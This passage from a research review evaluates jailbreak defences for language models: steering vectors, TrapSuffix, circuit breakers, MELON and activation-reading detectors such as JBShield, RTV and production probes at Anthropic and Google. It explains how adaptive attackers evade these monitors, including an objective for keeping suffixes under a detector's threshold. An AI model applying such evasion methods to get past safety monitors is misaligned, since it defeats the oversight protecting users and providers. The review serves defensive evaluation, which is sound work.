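Defenders can object that they steer towards refusal, while the vectors in these audits point towards compliance or weaken refusal by accident. Whether a vector points towards or away from refusal clearly matters. In the audit by Li and colleagues, vectors aligned with the refusal direction made jailbreaks less successful. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that safety steering improved robustness to a jailbreak prompt, and adds that the same direction with the opposite sign may increase unsafe behaviour.

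Li and Kasneci added and subtracted their three trait vectors, so their results allow a partial test of the objection. If these vectors weaken safety only by pushing against refusal, subtracting them should strengthen safety. The table gives the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, for the original vectors without CAST.

| Model | GCG, vector added | GCG, vector subtracted | All seven scenarios, added | All seven scenarios, subtracted |
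|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.6 | −19.5 | +10.5 | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +16.9 | −11.2 | +17.8 | −5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +12.4 | −0.2 | +11.0 | +3.4 |

Results on both Qwen models support the objection, including for suffix attacks. On Llama, subtracting the vectors barely affected GCG and made attacks slightly more successful on average. This is partly a floor effect, because only 1.5% of attacks succeeded on the unsteered Llama model and the rate had almost no room to fall. But a floor effect can't explain why subtracting the vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate by 12.7 points. Reversing a vector that weakens safety therefore doesn't reliably produce one that protects it.

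The overlap between jailbroken and harmless prompts is also a problem when a defender steers towards refusal, but there it leads to over-refusal, as any fixed-strength push does. Li and colleagues saw this in the Qwen models, where a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights happened to align with refusal and sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts. When Li and Kasneci removed only the limit on false refusals in their test on Llama, attack success fell by a further 1.4 points and false refusals rose by 15 points.

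The disturbance from a large push doesn't depend on the developer's intentions either. A strong push towards refusal may outweigh it, but none of these audits steered with the refusal direction itself, so they don't show at what strength the benefit ends. Defenders could measure this by comparing the effects of their vector with those of random vectors of the same length, on both jailbroken and plain requests.

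The objection doesn't cover defences that sometimes push the model towards compliance, as AdaSteer does to limit over-refusal. The results of Goyal and Daumé III apply directly to these defences.

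## Tests by attackers who know the defence

Most of the tests so far used fixed prompts or standard searches. They measure how a defence performs against existing attacks, but a provider also needs to know what happens once attackers learn how the defence works.

### How a constraint becomes part of the attack

An attacker who can calculate whether a suffix satisfies a constraint can search for suffixes that do. Suppose a defender computes a suspicion score $D(s)$ from the activations that suffix $s$ produces, and blocks the prompt if the score is above a limit $\tau$. Let $\ell(s)$ be the attacker's usual loss, which is low when the harmful opening is likely. The attacker can then minimise

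$$\ell(s) + \mu\,\max\big(0,\; D(s)-\tau\big).$$

The added term is zero for suffixes that pass, and $\mu$ is its weight. In a hypothetical example with a limit of 4 and $\mu = 1$, the search has found three suffixes.

| Suffix | Usual loss | Suspicion score | Loss with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 7 | 3.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |

A fixed attack chooses A, which the defender blocks, while the adaptive attack chooses B, which passes and still gives the harmful opening a probability of 41%. The attacker doesn't need an added term against defences that train or steer the model, because the ordinary search can be run on the defended model, where the loss already includes the defence's effect.

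An attacker can therefore search for a suffix like B, but one may not exist. Bailey and colleagues reported in 2024 that attackers can often find inputs that obtain harmful answers while producing activations that monitoring defences don't flag.

The argument is weaker if the attacker can't see or calculate the constraint. A user of a commercial chat service sees the replies but not the activations. Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped MELON, a defence against planted instructions. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions. An attacker who knows this can try to make the planted text work only in the real run. On Llama-3.3-70B, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it.

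A constraint can also work if no suffix can both satisfy it and obtain a harmful answer. A defender can test for this by tightening the constraint in steps and letting the attacker optimise again after each one. If the attack's success rate falls sharply while ordinary prompts still pass, the constraint probably blocks something the attack needs. The attacker has alternatives if the rate barely changes.

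Finally, the search may take too many queries to be practical. A standard GCG run already takes about 256,000 queries to find one short suffix, according to figures that Nasr and colleagues quote, and each extra condition makes acceptable suffixes rarer.

None of these exceptions helps a steering defence once attackers run the weights themselves and can skip the steering step.

### When the search fails for the wrong reason

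A failed attack may mean that no successful input exists, or only that the search didn't find it. Suppose a model complies once some quantity reaches 1, and a larger input raises that quantity smoothly from 0. An attacker can follow the slope to an input that works. If the defender rounds the quantity down to a whole number, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so it no longer shows the attacker which way to change the input. The same input still works, and an attacker who tries inputs without using the slope can find it.

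*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed in image classifiers that a defence that hides or distorts gradients can look robust in tests that rely on them, even if the model remains easy to fool.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, mislead the search on purpose. They choose 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text and fine-tune a small set of added weights. Let $s$ be a random suffix and $s'$ the same suffix with a trap token substituted. Two terms of their training loss are

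$$\max\big(0,\; \ell(s')-\ell(s)+\gamma\big) \;+\; \big(\ell_{\text{safe}}-\ell(s')\big).$$

The left term makes the trap suffix look better to the attacker than the random one, by a margin $\gamma$. The right term raises the loss of the trap suffix, so choosing it is less likely to produce a harmful answer. Du and colleagues add a term that shapes the gradients so that inserting a trap token looks like the attacker's best next move. Another term trains the model to answer trap suffixes with something harmless that doesn't sound like a refusal, so an attacker who checks only for refusal phrases stops too early. An ordinary language-modelling term keeps the model useful.

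The two terms in the formula add up to

$$\ell_{\text{safe}} - \min\big(\ell(s'),\; \ell(s)-\gamma\big).$$

TrapSuffix sets $\ell_{\text{safe}} = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.42$. Suppose that the harmful opening has a loss of 1.6 after the random suffix and 1.5 after the trap suffix. The sum that training minimises is then 2 − 1.18 = 0.82. Training lowers it by first raising the loss after the random suffix, and then the losses after both. TrapSuffix therefore also makes the harmful opening less likely after suffixes in general. This is ordinary hardening, and it could account for some or all of the defence's success.

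Du and colleagues report in their abstract that the average attack success rate falls below 0.01%, but their table gives it as the fraction 0.01, which is 1%. They also don't count a jailbreak as a success if they can trace it, meaning that the prompt contains at least one trap token. The attacker still receives a harmful answer in these cases.

The table below counts all harmful answers, as percentages, for five attacks on three models, with 100 requests per model. Probe is a faster version of GCG, JSAA is a random search, and Transfer searches for suffixes that also work on other models.

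| Attack | Harmful answers, undefended | Harmful answers, TrapSuffix | Harmful and not traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Probe | 30.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| AutoDAN | 46.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| JSAA | 85.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| Transfer | 69.3 | 30.3 | 0.0 |
| All five | 53.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

(Du and colleagues report 124 jailbreaks without giving the number of attempts. I have assumed that they cover all 1,500, which fits their other figures.)

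A fall from 53% to 8% is substantial, but Transfer still got harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests, even though the suffixes that succeeded all contained trap tokens. Tracing may also be less useful in practice than it seems. Du and colleagues describe the threshold as something like the 80th percentile of the share of trap tokens in ordinary prompts, and set it at 0. By that definition, up to a fifth of ordinary prompts could contain a trap token, so a provider couldn't just block every prompt that does.

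The adaptive tests used GCG on Qwen2.5-7B. In some runs the attacker knew some or all of the trap tokens to avoid, and in others it had up to eight times the usual number of search steps. No attack succeeded. However, the tests of trap knowledge used only 25 requests, and no successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 11%. Even against the undefended model, GCG succeeded on only 28% of requests. The training and test requests also came from the same set of 100 in JailbreakBench, so the model may have learned to avoid these particular answers.

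The traps may not be what stopped GCG. When Du and colleagues removed the four special terms from the training loss, one or two at a time, GCG still failed on all 25 requests, compared with a 16% success rate without the defence. The misleading gradients therefore weren't necessary for this result. Fine-tuning on the ordinary data alone might have had the same effect, but they don't report testing this.

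Several tests can help show whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the search was misled. An attacker with gradients has all the information available to one without them, so if a gradient-free search does better only on the defended model, the gradients are probably misleading. If a suffix found on another model works on the defended one, the direct search missed a working attack. An embedding attack with no limit on its perturbations should almost always succeed, so if it fails, that also suggests the search is faulty.

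The results for TrapSuffix are mixed. Suffixes that Transfer found on the undefended models all failed on the defended versions, which suggests that the models really changed, but ordinary fine-tuning also stopped many old suffixes in the salting experiment. TrapSuffix cut GCG's harmful answers by a factor of 12 but Transfer's by a factor of only 2.3, so the protection depends heavily on how the attacker searches. Du and colleagues do not report the most informative next tests, which would be Transfer with the trap tokens excluded, followed by an unlimited embedding attack. They acknowledge that attacks without an iterative search, such as rewording a request by hand, are outside the scope of the defence.

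### Attacks that require the weights

Circuit breakers, which turn the activations of harmful text away from their original direction, at first appeared to resist even unlimited embedding attacks. In the original evaluation, these attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these rates suspiciously low, since such attacks should succeed every time on other types of model. They improved the attack without tuning its settings and retested both models.

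| Embedding attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved search, 20 answers judged per request | 100% | 100% |

The final step counts an attack as successful if the judge calls any of 20 answers to a request harmful. This gives the attacker more chances to succeed, but also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 answers and found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, although other answers to that request were harmful. Among 20 answers that the judge had called harmless, three were harmful. The 100% success rate is therefore probably close to correct for this judge. Scoring with StrongREJECT might give a lower figure, as it did in the later test by Simko and colleagues.

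The improved attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. Circuit breakers therefore added no measurable protection against this attack, but the result does not show that they weakened the models. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat unrealistically strong for proprietary models. They consider it relevant mainly to models with published weights, and otherwise useful as a sanity check on claims of robustness.

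*Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, ICML 2026) tested an attacker who could change a model's activations but couldn't use gradients. The targets were 12 models that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks, including models trained with circuit breakers, RepBend, LAT and R2D2. The average harmfulness score rose from 6% to 70%. Each answer was graded from 0 to 1, so these percentages are average grades, not attack success rates.

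Llama-3-8B with LAT scored between 0.71 and 0.98, depending on the judge. Training on perturbed activations thus gave little protection against an attacker who could choose different perturbations. The most resistant model, whose developers had trained it against tampering with its weights, scored between 0.24 and 0.50. R2D2 was the next most resistant, but Chen, Dong and Xie found that it also answered harmless requests badly. Its low score therefore partly reflects general unhelpfulness, which matches the over-refusal that Xhonneux and colleagues had found.

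At a reviewer's request, they added three models defended by AdaSteer, which scored between 0.50 and 0.88. An earlier steering attack did about as well on two of the three, so AdaSteer's failure didn't depend on the new method. They argue that a steering defence is essentially a small addition to the model's weights, so it is unlikely to resist steering attacks better than other fine-tuning does. This argument is plausible for an attacker who controls the activations, but it doesn't show that someone typing text could manipulate the two measurements that set AdaSteer's strength.

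An attacker can adjust an image almost continuously, much like an embedding, but can submit it through an ordinary input channel. Chen, Dong and Xie optimised a single image against a model that accepts images and has circuit breakers, then gave the model the image with new harmful requests. Two judges scored the answers at 0.81 and 0.92, compared with 0.01 or less without an attack. Optimising the image required the model's weights.

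### Attacks by text alone

Token attacks are the better test for a provider that keeps its weights private. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each of the 12 defences they tested. The table gives the results by type of defence. The results for text classifiers come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Success of 95% or more |
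| Training | Circuit breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Success of 96% to 100% |
| Text classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% on PIGuard, 90% or more on the others |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel, success of 89% to 95% on two models with MELON |

The most relevant result is the 100% attack success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. In tests by Simko and colleagues, ordinary GCG succeeded only 2.9% of the time against circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B. The test conditions differed, but the gap is so large that the GCG figure is clearly a poor measure of what a capable attacker can do.

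The attacker was a language model that learned from its own attempts. Nasr and colleagues gave it the method section of the defence's paper, the HarmBench classifier's verdicts and a score based on the target model's output probabilities. It attacked through text, but had more information than an ordinary user of a chat service. It could also try many times, and only its best attempt counted. They checked the successful attacks by hand, because optimising against a classifier can produce answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. They don't show an example for circuit breakers, but the attacks they print against other defences are mostly readable text. The result shows that circuit breakers fail against some text, which need not resemble a GCG suffix.

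Circuit breakers are the only one of the 12 defences that directly constrains activations. The results for the other 11 show that designers often overestimate their defences, but they aren't evidence about embedding-space regularisation itself. Nasr and colleagues blame the failures of the trained defences on learning from a fixed set of attacks. They say that adversarial training that searches for new perturbations throughout training is an exception, and has given meaningful robustness against the kinds of attack used in the search. CAT and LAT both train this way, but Nasr and colleagues tested neither. Their argument does not settle whether robustness to perturbed embeddings or activations extends to an adaptive attacker who uses text.

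They also ran a competition, with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants tried to plant instructions that would take over an AI agent. These results therefore concern prompt injection, not jailbreaks. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 attempts per scenario.

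The comparison favours people somewhat, because it compares one run of the search with a whole crowd. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues didn't tell participants which defences were in use, so they succeeded without the knowledge that an adaptive attack is supposed to exploit. A defence that withstands an automated search may therefore fail against human attackers. The same probably applies to jailbreaks, although this competition didn't test them.

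### Repeated attempts and the attacker's costs

A low success rate per attempt doesn't protect a model if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. If a defence lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1%, attackers need about 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%. This is an improvement, but a program can make 1,000 attempts quickly unless the provider limits them.

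Real attempts are rarely independent. A 1% average could mean that one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, so repeating a request would not help. Attackers can also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded, depending on the model, yet participants still defeated every challenge.

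A defence that a determined attacker eventually breaks can still be valuable, as locks and passwords are, depending on how much effort it adds to the attack. For MELON, Nasr and colleagues report both the success rate of the automated search and the median number of queries it needed.

| Model | Success, no added defence | Success, MELON | Median queries, no added defence | Median queries, MELON |
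|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 89% | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 71% | 58 | 110 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 95% | 14 | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 96% | 84% | 37 | 77 |

MELON at most roughly doubled the median number of queries the search needed. The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so they understate the increase, but even 110 queries is a small obstacle. The choice of model mattered more than the defence. The search failed more often against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence than against Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON.

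Nasr and colleagues accept that security can rest on how much computation an attack needs, as it does in modern encryption, but not when the attack takes only a few days on rented processors. They also concede that detectors can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, and call detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

The disagreement is therefore largely about which attackers matter. Making attacks harder helps a provider most when each failed attempt risks exposing the attacker, for instance because the provider suspends suspicious accounts. It helps much less when an attacker can use published weights to search for an attack privately. Zou and colleagues also showed that attackers can reuse a suffix across requests and models, so many people may benefit from one long search.

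To support a claim about how much effort a defence adds to a jailbreak, a defender would have to measure how many attempts, or how much computing, an adaptive attacker needs to reach the same success rate with and without the defence. The training and steering studies mostly report attack success rates for a fixed number of attempts or amount of computing, which doesn't show how much more an attacker would need.

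## Detectors that read activations, in tests and in use

Detectors read the model's activations and block suspicious requests without changing the model itself. The model answers every other prompt exactly as before, so the harm to honest users comes from false alarms.

### JBShield's two scores

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, start from an observation about five open models. A jailbroken request still registers as harmful inside the model, but the jailbreak adds something else that pushes the model to comply. Their detector measures both, using activations at the last token of the prompt:

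$$s_t = \cos(h_t - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t), \qquad s_j = \cos(h_j - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j).$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_j$ are the prompt's activations at two chosen layers, and each $\mu$ is the average activation of harmless or harmful prompts at the same layer. $v_t$ is the main direction in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, and $v_j$ is the main direction in which jailbreaks differ from plain harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues call these the toxic concept and the jailbreak concept. The detector flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds.

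Suppose both thresholds are 0.5. The detector flags a prompt only if both scores are high, such as 0.8 and 0.7. It would pass a plain harmful request that scores 0.8 and 0.1, which the model refuses without help, and a harmless role-play prompt that scores 0.1 and 0.8. Requiring two high scores prevents some false alarms, but a jailbreak can get past the detector by scoring below just one threshold.

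Zhang and colleagues report that the detector recognised an average of 95% of jailbreaks across nine attacks and five models. They calibrated it separately for each attack with 30 examples, so the defender has to know which kind of attack to expect. When they put harmless content into 850 role-play jailbreaks, the false-alarm rate was 3% on Llama-2-7B but 81% on Mistral-7B.

When Derya and Sunar gave an attacker full knowledge of JBShield, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average on Llama-3-8B. That average excludes searches that produced no suffix, and counting them as failures gives 43%. The original paper had reported 0% in an adaptive test with 50 prompts per model. That is too many prompts for chance to explain the gap, so the earlier attack was almost certainly weaker.

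### Fifteen numbers and one distance

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), that reads more of the computation. It takes the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B and at the last five token positions. This gives 15 numbers for each prompt, which they call its fingerprint.

To decide whether a fingerprint $f$ is unusual, RTV uses the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far $f$ lies from the average $\mu$ of a group, taking into account how much each number varies and which numbers vary together:

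$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the group. Take only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. The formula then becomes

$$d(f) = \sqrt{\frac{f_1^2 - 1.8\,f_1 f_2 + f_2^2}{0.19}}.$$

The point (1, 1) lies at a distance of $\sqrt{0.2/0.19}$, or about 1.0, and the point (1, −1) lies at $\sqrt{3.8/0.19}$, or about 4.5. Each value in the second point is only one standard deviation from the average, so a detector that checked the values separately would not flag it. The distance is large because the two values nearly always rise and fall together, and here they have moved in opposite directions.

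RTV measures a prompt's distance from a group of 100 harmless prompts and from a group of 100 plain harmful ones, and uses the smaller distance as its score. It flags prompts that are far from both groups. Plain harmful requests pass, and RTV relies on the model to refuse them. The threshold is set so that about 5% of ordinary prompts exceed it. Unlike JBShield, RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

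Derya and Sunar report that RTV achieved an AUROC of 0.99 against the prompts from their attack on JBShield. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so guessing would give 0.5. At the chosen threshold, RTV flagged all 164 attack prompts, along with 7% of the harmless test prompts and 3% of the plain harmful ones. At a stricter threshold allowing 1% false alarms, it flagged 81% of the attacks.

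These attack prompts were aimed at JBShield and were not adapted to RTV. Derya and Sunar also designed RTV after studying what was distinctive about this attack, so the result is a poor guide to how RTV would perform against others. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector recognised on Llama-3-8B. The RTV figures come from 50 prompts per attack, except in the last row.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
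|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |
| Harmful requests in Base64 code | 97 | 100 |
| Adaptive attack on JBShield | about 0 | 100 |

RTV did worse than JBShield on ordinary GCG suffixes and on both attacks that produce readable text. PAIR was the hardest attack for both detectors, probably because its prompts resemble harmless ones in their activations as well as their wording.

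RTV gained less from reading several layers than from reading several positions. With all five positions, layer 18 alone gave an AUROC of 0.992 and recognised 98% of the attack prompts. With all three layers but only the last position, RTV recognised 93%. The extra layers might still matter against an attacker who targets the detector, but Derya and Sunar didn't run that attack on a single-layer version.

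### An attacker who knows the detector

Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV, assuming an attacker who knew its directions, statistics and threshold. The stronger of their two attacks obtained a harmful answer and escaped detection for 7 of 100 requests, using 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%.

The factor of 13 mostly reflects the fixed limit on steps per search, which most searches reached or nearly reached. An attack that never succeeded would have scored a factor of 15. Successful searches took only about 4.6 times as many steps. For a defender, the search effort per successful attack is a more useful measure because it includes failed searches, and RTV raised it by a factor of roughly 90 to 100.

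They attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. The attacker has to push the activations away from the refusal direction to jailbreak the model, but they argue that he also has to keep them aligned with it to look harmless, because in their measurements harmless prompts have mostly positive similarities to the direction and harmful prompts have negative ones. However, they define the direction as the harmful average minus the harmless one, which should make harmful prompts the more similar group, so the sign has apparently flipped somewhere between the definition and the measurements.

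Whichever sign is right, weakening refusal should move a harmful prompt towards the harmless ones. In the earlier two-number example, harmful requests had an average projection of 6.4 and harmless ones 1.4. An attacker who lowers a harmful prompt's projection from 6.4 to 1.4 makes progress on both goals.

The results don't show a conflict between the goals either. If the goals conflicted, some searches should have ended with a prompt that escaped detection but that the model refused, and none did. This doesn't prove that the goals support each other, because about 95% of the searches overcame the model's refusal. Even if the goals were unrelated, all of the dozen or so prompts that escaped detection would probably have overcome it too.

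A simpler explanation is that matching 15 correlated numbers at once is harder than changing one. The attack may also have been weaker than intended. One term in its objective is meant to reward looking harmless, but as printed it rewards distance from the harmless group. Of the weights Derya and Sunar tried for this term, the smallest worked best in a pilot test, as one would expect if the term was hurting the attack. If the code matches the printed formula, the attack was partly optimised to look less harmless, and 7% is probably too low. If the formula is only a misprint, the result stands. The code was not yet public when they wrote the paper, so readers couldn't check.

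The test covered one model and one family of suffix searches, and it left out embedding attacks. Derya and Sunar acknowledge that Bailey and colleagues had already defeated detectors that apply Mahalanobis distance to raw activations, and they leave open whether similar attacks would defeat RTV. Derya and Sunar's attacks also tried only to resemble harmless prompts, although RTV passes anything that resembles a plain harmful request. Passing these prompts is safe only if the model always refuses such requests, and the independent refusal directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that it might not.

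An attacker may not need an optimised suffix. RTV missed 42% of the PAIR prompts, which weren't designed to evade it, although some of those prompts may not have drawn a harmful answer.

### A probe in front of a classifier

False alarms are the more immediate obstacle to using a detector like RTV. If 100 of a million prompts were attacks, a detector with a 7% false-alarm rate would flag about 70,000 harmless prompts along with the attacks. A provider can't block that many, but it can afford to run a second, more expensive check on them.

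*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built for its Claude models. It screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe on the model's activations. At each token $t$, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one vector $\psi_t$ and computes a score, $z_t = w^\top\psi_t + b$.

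The probe keeps reading activations while the model writes its answer, whereas JBShield and RTV read them only at the end of the prompt. To evade the probe, a suffix therefore has to make the request look harmless and also keep the activations looking harmless while the model writes the harmful text.

Reading token by token makes training harder, because each training label applies to a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may begin with a harmless paragraph, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the loss at each position by

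$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. With $\tau = 1$ and averaged scores of −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. Training therefore concentrates on the most suspicious part of a conversation. If the conversation is harmless, a confident false alarm anywhere in it is costly. In their tests, the probe worked best with both the averaging and the weighting.

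The researchers tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations in a public collection. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but the researchers don't say how many more. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the probe, because they were recorded before the test.

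The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In one example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe sends suspicious conversations to the Haiku classifier, and the full system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block them. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, or about 1% of what the probe had sent. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of the traffic was flagged wrongly.

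The table compares the system with three earlier versions. A vulnerability here means an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Cost, relative to the first | Traffic flagged | Vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
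| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The system with the probe uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the two-classifier version. It flags slightly more traffic than either.

The red-teaming results are harder to credit to the probe. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the full system, with rewards of up to $35,000, and found one vulnerability. None of their attacks answered all eight questions in enough detail. But if the system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-classifier version, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one doesn't show an improvement. Even at the rate of the oldest version, the average would be 3.7, and testers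 would find one or none about 12% of the time. (This treats attempts as independent, which they aren't quite.)

On the recorded attacks, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for the combination using the same data they tested it on, but equal weights did almost as well.

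The testers worked through text and could see what the system blocked, so they could adapt their attacks by trial and error, but they didn't have the probe's weights or scores. On the two-classifier version, the reward programme's testers had found no attack that got the system to answer all the questions. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks, with considerable effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find one on the newer system is therefore encouraging but doesn't rule one out.

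### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind. The probes read only the input and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Long prompts were the hardest problem. Some contain nearly a million tokens, and a probe that averages its score over all of them can miss a short harmful request. For example, if 10 tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. A simple averaging probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts.

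Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the harmful part but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise, a probe that calculates a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares its errors with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model asked to classify the same prompts. All figures are percentages.

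| Type of prompt | Error counted | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts | False alarm | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | False alarm | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Plain attack requests | Missed | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Known jailbreaks, including suffixes | Missed | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed | 26.3 | 13.5 |
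| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks than on plain attack requests, perhaps because the jailbreak text itself looks suspicious. It missed far more of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive red teaming, but the other model rewrote each request only once and got no feedback from the probe. That makes it a fixed attack in the sense used here, and an attacker who could learn from the probe's decisions would probably do better.

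The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Kramár and colleagues say in a caption that it also performs better, but its weighted error in their main table is 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

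These figures come from test collections, not live traffic. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini models, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment. They report no false-alarm rate or red-team result for the deployed system, and say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
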